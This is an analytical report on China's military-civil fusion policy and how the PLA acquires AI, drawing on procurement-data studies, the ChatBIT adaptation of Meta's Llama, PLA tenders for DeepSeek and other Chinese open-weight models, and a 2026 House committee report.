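# China's military-civil fusion as a contrasting model for acquiring military AI

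## What military-civil fusion is and how it is meant to supply military AI

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of integrating its civilian and defense economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. It covers weapons, logistics, infrastructure and plans for mobilizing civilian resources in a war. Artificial intelligence is an important part of it because much of China's AI expertise is in companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has to get that expertise from them.

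The Pentagon faces the same problem and deals with it mainly by contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that either side may walk away from a deal. The consequences for a firm that does so are less settled. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk". A California judge called the label unlawful retaliation in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a federal appeals court upheld it in a separate case the next month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A Chinese company that dislikes its government's terms has much less recourse to courts or newspapers, and its government has a standing policy for drawing civilian technology into the military.

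### From integration to fusion

Military-civil fusion had a predecessor in civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*), which Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978 and which ran mostly in the opposite direction. Deng encouraged the state firms that armed the military to make civilian and dual-use goods as well, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military innovation, explains in a 2019 essay for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, that rebuilding the civilian economy came first because Mao's policies had devastated it.

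Hu Jintao introduced the present term, *junmin ronghe*, in 2007. Xi Jinping then made military-civil fusion a national strategy, which his government formally launched in 2015. By then the civilian economy had become the stronger partner, and the leadership wanted the military to draw on it. The change of wording is easy to miss in English because official translations often render both Chinese phrases as "civil-military integration". That is also the ordinary name for the sharing of technology, facilities and staff between defense and commercial industry in any country.

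In recent years Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they see no change in the underlying goals. Xi's phrase "integrated national strategic system" refers to much the same thing. How often "military-civil fusion" appears in official documents would therefore be a poor measure of how much effort Beijing is putting into it.

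### Why the PLA wants AI from outside

Chinese military writers describe modernization in stages. Mechanization brought machinery, "informatization" brought networks and data, and the current goal, "intelligentization", is built on AI and related technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study, reports that the PLA hopes intelligentization will speed up decisions, make strikes more precise, and partly compensate for what it sees as weak judgment in its own officer corps.

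The big state-owned defense firms have struggled to build the technology this requires. They were protected from competition for decades, so they had little reason to work quickly, and software was never their strength. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation, reaches a similar view from purchasing records. It describes a privately owned company that has won AI hardware orders worth tens of millions of renminbi from the PLA and other defense buyers, and infers that traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand. That is plausible, though a lower price would also explain the orders.

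### The instruments

The leadership created the Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion in January 2017 as the top body in the system, with Xi as its head. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) puts its membership at 26 senior figures from the party's highest committee, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Provinces and some cities have set up their own versions. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) testified to a US congressional commission that it was difficult to tell how well all these bodies coordinate.

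Money comes through investment funds that mix state and commercial capital. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Kania and Lorand Laskai counted more than 35 such funds founded since 2015, with a nominal total of over $68.5 billion. For comparison, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, had a 2019 budget of $44 million.

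The comparison overstates the size of the Chinese funds, because the $68.5 billion is what their sponsors expected to raise over several years. Most government financing vehicles in China need outside investors for about two-thirds of their capital, and officials often announce the target before they have the money. Some funds do not spend what they raise, and some may pass money back to the state-owned defense firms whose dominance the policy was supposed to reduce. No one outside the system seems to know what the funds have bought. Estimates of the total also vary widely. Kania's 2019 essay put it at hundreds of billions of renminbi, while her 2023 testimony mentioned "tens of billions" for roughly 2016 to 2020.

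Local governments contribute industrial parks and "demonstration zones" where military customers and young companies can meet. Hainan's zone concentrates on deep-sea technology. In Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, an industry alliance for military-civil fusion has grown to around 600 members. Tianjin has an AI center that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The zones follow local strengths and ambitions, so the system is much less orderly than the "top-level design" Xi describes in his speeches.

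Companies that register as military suppliers also receive government subsidies and a better reputation. McFaul and colleagues think the larger attraction is the invitation-only work a firm may get after delivering on a public contract, which often has better margins than work in the crowded civilian market.

Licensing, however, makes it harder for private companies to enter defense work. The permits can take years and cost as much as 1 million renminbi, about $141,000 when Kania and Laskai wrote. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate for developing or producing advanced weapons systems, though many military suppliers do not need it. The rules also disqualified companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau. This shuts out many of the firms with the best AI, because they raised money abroad. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its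 American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. Reformers have tried to streamline the permits, but the state has no easy way to open defense work to more companies while keeping it secret.

The last instrument is public tendering. In 2015 the PLA opened a website for equipment procurement so that companies without connections could find out what the military wanted to buy. This may be the most important reform for AI, because it lets small software companies bid even though they cannot lobby generals.

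### From request to award

A purchase begins with a request for proposals, in which a buyer sets out what it wants and invites bids. For example, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reports in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice in March 2025 for a cyber range, a closed network for practicing attack and defense. Buyers often want delivery within three to six months of signing, and the sums are usually small, which suggests to Probasco and colleagues that the PLA is experimenting. Many buyers also require bidders to have at least three years of operating history, which excludes the newest companies, often the interesting ones in this field.

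Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the Peoples Liberation Army* (2024) describes one example, the "Wisdom Rock" projects. The PLA wanted a layered security system that would centralize information from every level of its operations, including analysis of how personnel behave. A working version could assess whether facilities, equipment and people were ready to deploy, and could flag possible insider threats. The PLA put the work out to tender, and Hunan GEOSUN Hi-technology won. The company holds 130 patents and had bid on nine military tenders since 2020, winning seven. Its founder is a former president of Central South University, so the company already had a connection to the state.

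The buyer then publishes an award notice with the product, the winner and, in about three-quarters of cases, the price. If suppliers competed, the notice also lists up to three of the bidders. If the buyer negotiated with a single supplier, it publishes a sole-source notice instead.

The public record generally ends at the contract award, before delivery, and a contract's title may not reveal everything it covers. In late 2022, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million renminbi (about $354,000) whose required deliverables included Nvidia hardware. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* recounts the case and cautions that such records do not establish whether restricted items ever arrived. Some bidders also misrepresent themselves. In February 2026, the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a private IT company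 with 266 employees, from its procurement for a year over falsified bidding materials, an offense that *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) calls common.

### Who the suppliers are

The oldest group is the state-owned defense firms. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars, command systems and drone-swarming software. NORINCO is the army's traditional arms maker, and other state-owned firms specialize in missiles, ships or aircraft. These conglomerates own research institutes that do much of the technical work. One CETC institute in Nanjing advertises data-fusion products, which combine information from many sensors, and tools to help commanders make decisions.

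The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, is itself a supplier. Its Institute of Automation works on computer vision and robotics and holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. Other suppliers include the Seven Sons of National Defense, public universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry: Northwestern Polytechnical, Harbin Engineering, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them. Civilian universities answer to the education ministry or to local governments, but some also sell to the PLA. Tsinghua, for instance, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

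CSET calls the remaining companies nontraditional vendors, meaning suppliers that do not themselves report state ownership. The label is based on what a company discloses, so it is weak evidence of how independent the company is. iFlytek Digital, a speech and translation business, was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues treat Sichuan Tengden, which sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, as a model of what Beijing wants from the policy. It may well be one, but its founder used to design fighter aircraft at a state-owned firm, and two regional governments made large investments in it.

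### A remedy for weakness, partly copied from America

In a 2021 brief, Kania and Laskai argued against four beliefs that they thought had distorted American policy: that Xi invented military-civil fusion, that it gave China a decisive advantage, that Chinese law forced companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese company already did.

Their main point, about the second belief, is that leaders who already had a fused economy would not need a commission, dozens of funds and constant exhortation to create one. On this reading, the policy responds to an old complaint that the defense industry is cut off from the most inventive part of the economy, and the effort put into it suggests how hard that problem has been to fix. Judging by the record, a policy meant to correct a weakness can still work.

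By 2023, Kania thought military-civil fusion was probably on track to exceed comparable American efforts in scope, with more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms.

Several of the instruments are modeled on American ones. Chinese commentators describe the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission as a counterpart to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, and the PLA runs DARPA-style prize competitions. In Shenzhen, the same commission set up a "rapid response small group" to find commercial technology for military use. Some Chinese reports called it "China's DIUx", after the original name of the Defense Innovation Unit. The group's early projects included intelligent target recognition, and it later opened units in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. Chinese scholars also use "military-civil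 fusion" to describe the American system, which many of them consider more fused than China's.

### Incentive or compulsion

American officials have described a much harsher system. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that they had to do so under penalty of law. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Google's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military. If they are right, any technology accessible to China will reach the PLA, so it hardly matters which Chinese partner an American company picks.

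As of January 2021, Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation in military-civil fusion compulsory. The legislature had a draft law on the policy in 2018, but it made little progress over the next two years, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal framework was holding the policy back. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment as the source of a legal requirement, but the text appears to be from the Communist Party's own constitution, which binds party members and lists the policy as one of several strategies.

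Chinese law gives the state broad grounds for demanding help from companies. Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives citizens and enterprises "duties and obligations to safeguard national security", and the party's idea of national security includes the economy, science and technology. The 1997 National Defense Law provided for legal action against anyone who refused to perform national defense obligations. The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law have similarly vague provisions. None of these laws sets up a procedure for handing technology to the PLA, but an official who wanted to pressure a company could easily find an article to cite. Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state can also take a particular technology from a particular company without relying on any law.

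The disagreement is therefore about whether coercion can work at scale. Kania and Laskai argue that it cannot sustain an arms industry, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and people who work under orders do not innovate together. They also point out that companies comply reluctantly. When the internet regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, Didi delivered it on paper. This example is limited evidence, because the regulator was civilian and Didi might have responded differently to the military. Kania still held in 2023 that coercion is feasible but unlikely to work as a system.

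The argument fits drones and radars better than it fits software. A trained AI model is a file, so one transfer may be enough. If the developer has published it for anyone to download, the PLA can obtain it without incentives or threats, whether the model is American or Chinese. But the PLA needs willing suppliers to adapt the model to military data and keep it running. It had few when Kania and Laskai wrote. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

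## What procurement records show about who supplies the PLA with AI

The 2 percent figure is an estimate by Chinese experts that is hard for outsiders to check. Procurement notices are better evidence, because anyone who collects enough of them can count which suppliers win contracts. Researchers at CSET have done so for AI contracts from 2020 and again for 2023 and 2024.

### From notices to a dataset

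The largest public count of contract winners comes from a 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues. They searched Chinese military procurement documents published between January 2023 and December 2024 for keywords such as "neural network", "target recognition" and "unmanned", then tested each hit in two ways. One test looked for further keywords in the project's title that pointed toward AI ("drone", "software") or away from it ("hospital", "canteen"). The other used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to check the notice against a written definition. If the two tests gave different results, a person decided. This left 2,857 award notices. The researchers used the same model to extract the winner, the price and the other bidders, and checked part of its output by hand.

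The definition of "AI-related" is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes data collection and labeling, as well as hardware that might run AI. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, for example, won 12 of the contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. The total of 2,857 therefore includes many purchases that an engineer would not call AI projects.

McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary named one. This gave 1,560 contract winners, 338 of which had won at least twice. They used company websites and business registrations to sort only these repeat winners into state-owned firms, research institutions and nontraditional vendors.

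iFlytek Digital is a good test of the last label. It won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a system to support decisions. Its former parent, iFlytek, helped build surveillance systems for the Chinese government and has been on the Entity List, an American export blacklist, since 2019. iFlytek Digital still counts as nontraditional, and McFaul and colleagues accept that many companies in this group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the size of the group is an upper limit on how many independent companies are among the repeat winners.

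### The 2020 baseline

Private companies were already selling AI to the PLA before 2023. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched public records of 18,354 equipment contracts awarded by PLA units and state-owned defense firms from April to November 2020. They used 14 keywords and removed irrelevant hits by hand, which left 343 AI contracts, or 1.9 percent of the total. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

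Only 205 of those contracts had a published price. They averaged $240,000, for a total of about $49 million. To estimate total AI spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues applied the 1.9 percent share to the PLA's whole equipment budget of roughly $86 billion, which gave more than $1.6 billion a year. The estimate holds only if AI makes up about the same share of secret purchases as of public ones.

The totals of 343 and 2,857 contracts can't be compared to measure growth, because the two studies searched differently and covered periods of different length. The 2025 study allows a better comparison. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent by the study's own counts, although it reports 16 percent. The total value rose 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. The researchers could not compare full years because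 they lacked a set of contracts from January to April 2023.

CSET also compared 119 Chinese and 300 American military AI contracts from April to November 2020. The Chinese contracts went to 102 vendors and the American ones to 249. That is about 1.2 contracts per vendor in each country, so a scattered supplier base is poor evidence that China has a distinctive model. The two militaries also bought AI for similar purposes, especially autonomous vehicles and intelligence tools. They differed more in their use of universities, which won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones. The samples are small, and the pandemic was disrupting supply chains at the time.

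### Contracts and money

Who led in 2023 and 2024 depends on whether one counts contracts or money. The table covers the 338 suppliers that won more than one contract. The contract total for state-owned firms is estimated from their average contract value.

| Group | Organizations | Contracts won | Published value | Share of published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
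| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Private companies appear to have become the PLA's main AI suppliers by number of contracts. However, the old state-owned firms still appear to get most of the $387.1 million awarded.

Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) presented the study under a headline about "weaponized AI startups", although the article noted that most buying still centers on large state-owned companies and research institutions. The word "startups" fits much of the group, since 208 of the 243 nontraditional vendors have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. It is a poor fit for some of the article's examples, such as JOUAV and the satellite-data company PIESAT, which both trade on the Shanghai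 stock exchange.

Much of the difference in value comes from state-owned firms' research institutes, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors combined. The CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million for a single big-data system, while PIESAT received $572,622 for a system to analyze big data and apply AI.

The number of contracts is a better measure of how open the market is to newcomers, while contract value better shows which suppliers the PLA relies on for large projects. Value is a rough guide to military importance, because a useful algorithm can be cheap and an expensive contract may be mostly for servers.

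State-owned firms' 63 percent share excludes organizations that won only one contract. McFaul and colleagues did not classify these 1,222 organizations, which account for about 43 percent of the award notices. Published values for the whole dataset total $535.5 million, including $148.4 million outside the table. State-owned firms' known share of the full amount is 45 percent. If every one-time winner were a nontraditional vendor, that group would have received slightly more money than the state-owned firms. That assumption is extreme, but many one-time winners probably are nontraditional vendors, because such vendors make up three-quarters of the repeat winners with fewer than ten contracts. Prices are also missing for 36 percent of research institutions' contracts, compared with just over 20 percent for the other two groups, so the table understates what universities and laboratories earned.

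Secrecy, however, probably makes public records overstate the newcomers' share of all military AI work. About a quarter of the procurement records that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected for 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and they think the most expensive AI projects are classified. The PLA also uses public notices partly to reach companies it does not already know, whereas it can approach CETC directly. Private companies' invitation-only work also stays out of the public record, which partly offsets this bias.

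### How open the competition is

Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, and state-owned firms won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think these similar rates challenge the belief that state-owned firms face little competition, at least for the contracts in their data.

The success rates are limited evidence because they leave out many losing bidders. A notice lists no more than three bidders, so a company that came fourth does not appear. More seriously, the calculation covers only organizations that won at least twice. Another 2,229 bid and never won, and the researchers did not classify them. If most of those were small private companies, the true success rate for nontraditional vendors would be much lower. Still, the figures suggest that private companies that have become regular suppliers can compete successfully with state-owned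 firms in the contests they enter.

The group of top suppliers has changed less. Twenty-five organizations won 23 percent of the contracts. Eleven of the 15 with the most contracts were state-owned firms or research institutions with defense ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90.

Major weapons are even harder for private companies to sell. The PLA has historically bought them only from state-owned firms, usually without competition. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, is the notable exception. It sold its TB-001 drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Tengden also won six of the AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

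The sale shows that a private company can get past the old barrier, but one drone does not mean the PLA has opened its weapons market. Tengden's founder had a state-sector background, and the company had regional government money. A Shenzhen software firm without such connections would find this much harder.

### Civilian universities

The Seven Sons of National Defense, universities that exist largely to serve the arms industry, won 114 contracts, 33 of which went to Northwestern Polytechnical. Civilian universities also won contracts, which is more surprising because several of them had little public record of military work.

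The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by the risk that working with them will help the PLA. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it had rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low. The other eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won three, including one for prototype hardware that lets a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

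These are applied projects with a military customer, so they are hard to dismiss as basic research that the PLA happens to find useful. They are also small, and a university with three contracts over two years may have one interested professor and no institutional commitment to defense work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's commitment is clearer. It has 15 contracts and cooperation agreements with state-owned defense firms, and its president praised its work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech.

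### Did the policy cause this?

Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors date from after 2010, and 73 of them opened between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was making military-civil fusion a national strategy. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy produced this pattern. China's whole technology sector was also growing quickly in those years, and many of the older companies took up AI later because it had become a good business.

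Sichuan and Shaanxi, old centers of the arms industry, are home to 27 and 23 of the repeat winners. Guangdong, which includes Shenzhen, has 20, and Zhejiang, which has become a leading center for AI, has only five. If commercial AI talent were moving freely into defense work, Zhejiang should have more. Being close to military customers and to engineers who have worked for them seems to matter at least as much as being close to commercial AI talent. This evidence is only suggestive, since a company's headquarters may be far from where it does the work.

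### What the PLA asks for

Award notices give few details about the product. Requests for proposals give more, and Probasco and colleagues used the same selection method to collect over 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Their February 2026 study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later work.

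Many buyers wanted software that combines data from different sensors or helps commanders make decisions. Some hoped to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media. Others wanted to track ships, recognize submarines from sonar, or calculate the orbits of satellites, all of which would help counter American strengths. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also sought tools to detect such fakes.

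Much of the list is more ordinary. PLA units wanted ocean weather forecasts, machine translation of Ukrainian documents, and cameras for the gates of military bases. One asked for a tool to check phones for signs of gambling.

Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their claims about what the PLA emphasizes therefore depend on their reading of a large subset. They also included doubtful cases, such as requests about space in which "target" could mean something to attack or just an object to detect, and "algorithm" could mean ordinary orbital calculations without AI. Other researchers cannot easily check these judgments, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. CSET did publish the raw award data for the 2020 contracts.

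None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The usual deadline of three to six months favors bidders that already have a product that nearly meets the requirements, as commercial software companies often do. That deadline is less suitable for systems that need long testing or new hardware.

Some requests name a specific commercial product. ETO mentions DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, and the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents that call for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The company that wins such a contract may not have developed the technology. In 2020, a PLA university hired an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou to supply an AI system for grouping online opinion. The related products it advertised came from another company, Ruijie Networks. A ranking of contract winners can therefore omit developers whose work the PLA is using.

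Probasco and colleagues also could not tell from the requests which proposals led to usable systems or whether the PLA adopted them. They suspect that the small budgets reflect low expectations for each project. If so, many of these purchases may have failed with no sign of it in the public record.

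## Military systems built on open-weight and foreign models

Open-weight models give the PLA an important way to get AI that does not appear in procurement records. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the models and then run or modify them without the developers' help. A military laboratory can therefore start work without buying anything.

The public evidence about these systems is mostly research papers and tenders. A paper shows that someone tried an idea, usually in a laboratory or simulation, and a tender shows that a military buyer wanted something, but neither shows that ordinary units use a system in their work. Much of the alarm about Chinese military AI comes from treating papers and tenders as if they were fielded systems.

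### ChatBIT

The best-known case became public on November 1, 2024, when Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Cheung (2024), of the Jamestown Foundation, published a longer account the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. The ChatBIT team included Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Other members came from Minzu University and from Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.

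Pomfret and Pang date the paper to June 2024 and identify the base model as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung cites the paper in his discussion of low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This takes little enough computing power that a team without a large data center can do it.

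Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) in most models' training data. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the expensive training. A small set of records can teach a trained model military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer, but it is much less likely to improve the model's reasoning.

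Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT beat some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models. A quick reader of the coverage may apply the 90 percent figure to ChatBIT itself. Cheung names one of the models it beat as Vicuna-13B, a derivative of Llama. The figure is generous even for Vicuna, because its developers claimed in March 2023 only that it had about 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge.

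The ChatBIT team's own tests were narrow. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. A model trained on military dialogues tends to produce the expected phrases whether or not its answer is right. The researchers also gave examples, including one in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

The ChatBIT paper reports modest results. It does not say whether anyone had put the model into service, and it lists strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in the future. According to Cheung, the academy's researchers think the model's performance shows it is ready for deployment, but developers often think this about their own work.

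State-owned defense firms have published similar papers. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, while other AI agents made the tactical adjustments. Scores for successful jamming rose by about 25 to 31 percent. A NORINCO team studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Cheung covers the jamming work under a heading that includes "Deployed", but his text describes only studies and a simulation.

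### A license the PLA could ignore

Meta's license prohibited the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. A Meta spokesperson added that a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Neither of them offered a way to stop the PLA, since Meta can't take back a file that someone has already downloaded.

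On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. The timing made the announcement look like a response to ChatBIT, but talks with so many contractors had probably taken Meta more than a few days. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had probably restrained American defense contractors more than it restrained the PLA, because the contractors had reason to obey it.

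Military-civil fusion is a policy for bringing suppliers into defense work. The PLA did not need that policy to obtain Llama, because Meta had released the model's weights publicly. It could download them without Beijing directing Meta to do anything and without an export license from Washington.

Military-civil fusion still matters after developers download an open-weight model. ChatBIT's developers needed military dialogue records, which Meta does not have, and worked with university researchers outside the PLA.

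### The move to Chinese models

By the time ChatBIT made the news, at least one PLA buyer had already sought a Chinese model, GLM from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a congressional report whose procurement records include the buyer's October 2024 notice for the GLM model family.

Chinese developers have since given the PLA a much better choice. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese labs publish their weights, and outside developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. A PLA laboratory that wants the best free model now has little reason to pick an American one. The move to Chinese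 models was probably gradual. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA and the defense industry have "very likely" built intelligence tools on both foreign and domestic models, including those from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

ETO reports that a PLA unit issued a tender in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to help direct groups of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

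It is hard to tell how common such requests are. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens in six months of notices from 2025, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). ETO's examples are fairly strong evidence that PLA units want DeepSeek, but the number of units is unknown.

Papers from military institutions make stronger claims. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and related institutes reported that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than "GPT-4-class" systems. Another paper said DeepSeek was one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so these comparisons are based on guesses.

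Other PLA experts are more skeptical. According to Jamestown, authors at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned platforms and the "more compact" V3 better suited. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the two have the same number of parameters, so either their claim or Jamestown's summary of it must be wrong. V3 reportedly sometimes produced over-aggressive target assignments, and evaluators at defense institutes reportedly complained of uneven response times and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

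### The companies that install them

Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, which fits the large number of nontraditional vendors in CSET's award data. These companies are mainly integrators that install another developer's model on hardware the military accepts and adapt it to the customer's task. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* argues that a free model makes companies compete on speed, which favors small ones. This is plausible, although a state-owned firm can download DeepSeek just as easily.

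Suppliers such as Shanxi 100 Trust, whose large hardware orders and later ban are described above, are hard to judge from outside. The company builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and it may work on classified projects. Its customers include the state-owned space and missile conglomerate CASC, and it claims that Xi has reviewed its products three times.

Accounts differ on what 100 Trust sold. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* credits the company with some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek integration contracts, but Jamestown describes its defense contracts as "all for AI hardware". If Jamestown is right, the orders are good evidence that the PLA wants domestic computers that can run AI, but weak evidence that 100 Trust is skilled at adapting models.

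The procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force imposed the ban, which covers every branch of the military and also applies to the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. The offense concerned bidding documents, so it does not prove that servers already delivered were faulty. But 100 Trust's security clearance and large contracts had evidently not guaranteed honest bids. An analyst who counted contract awards would have ranked the company among the PLA's most important private AI suppliers.

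The move to Chinese hardware is also less complete than such companies' advertising implies. Cheung told Reuters that more PLA contractors were claiming to use only domestic equipment. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but could not confirm a wider shift to domestic hardware. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model.

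The DeepSeek model that best fits the name "DeepSeek-70B" is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If the laboratory meant this model, it was asking for an American model that a Chinese company had trained further, running on American chips.

### The House committees' report

The most recent collection of tenders appeared on November 20, 2026, in a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans. The report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, with a smaller part on the PLA evidence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as the report's central examples.

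Several of the notices are about running models on closed military networks. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May a buyer asked for comments on a project that would require four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax) to work without internet access. The buyer planned to use them to write software and build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Another notice was for AI to help with medical records and clinical decisions.

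The most worrying notice, dated July 10, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui notice that ETO dates to March 2025 uses the same two phrases, so the two notices may be for one project that the PLA advertised twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The report's annex on Zhipu alleges that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees link the bureau to signals intelligence and cyber espionage, and have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between it and Zhipu. According to IANS, the committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

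A working relationship between the PLA and Zhipu, if one exists, matters more than another tender. The PLA can download GLM without contacting Zhipu, so the relationship would presumably offer something more, such as technical support, custom training or early access to unreleased models. That would be military-civil fusion in the usual sense. But the visitors might instead have come for a sales demonstration, and outsiders cannot tell which it was without knowing what they discussed.

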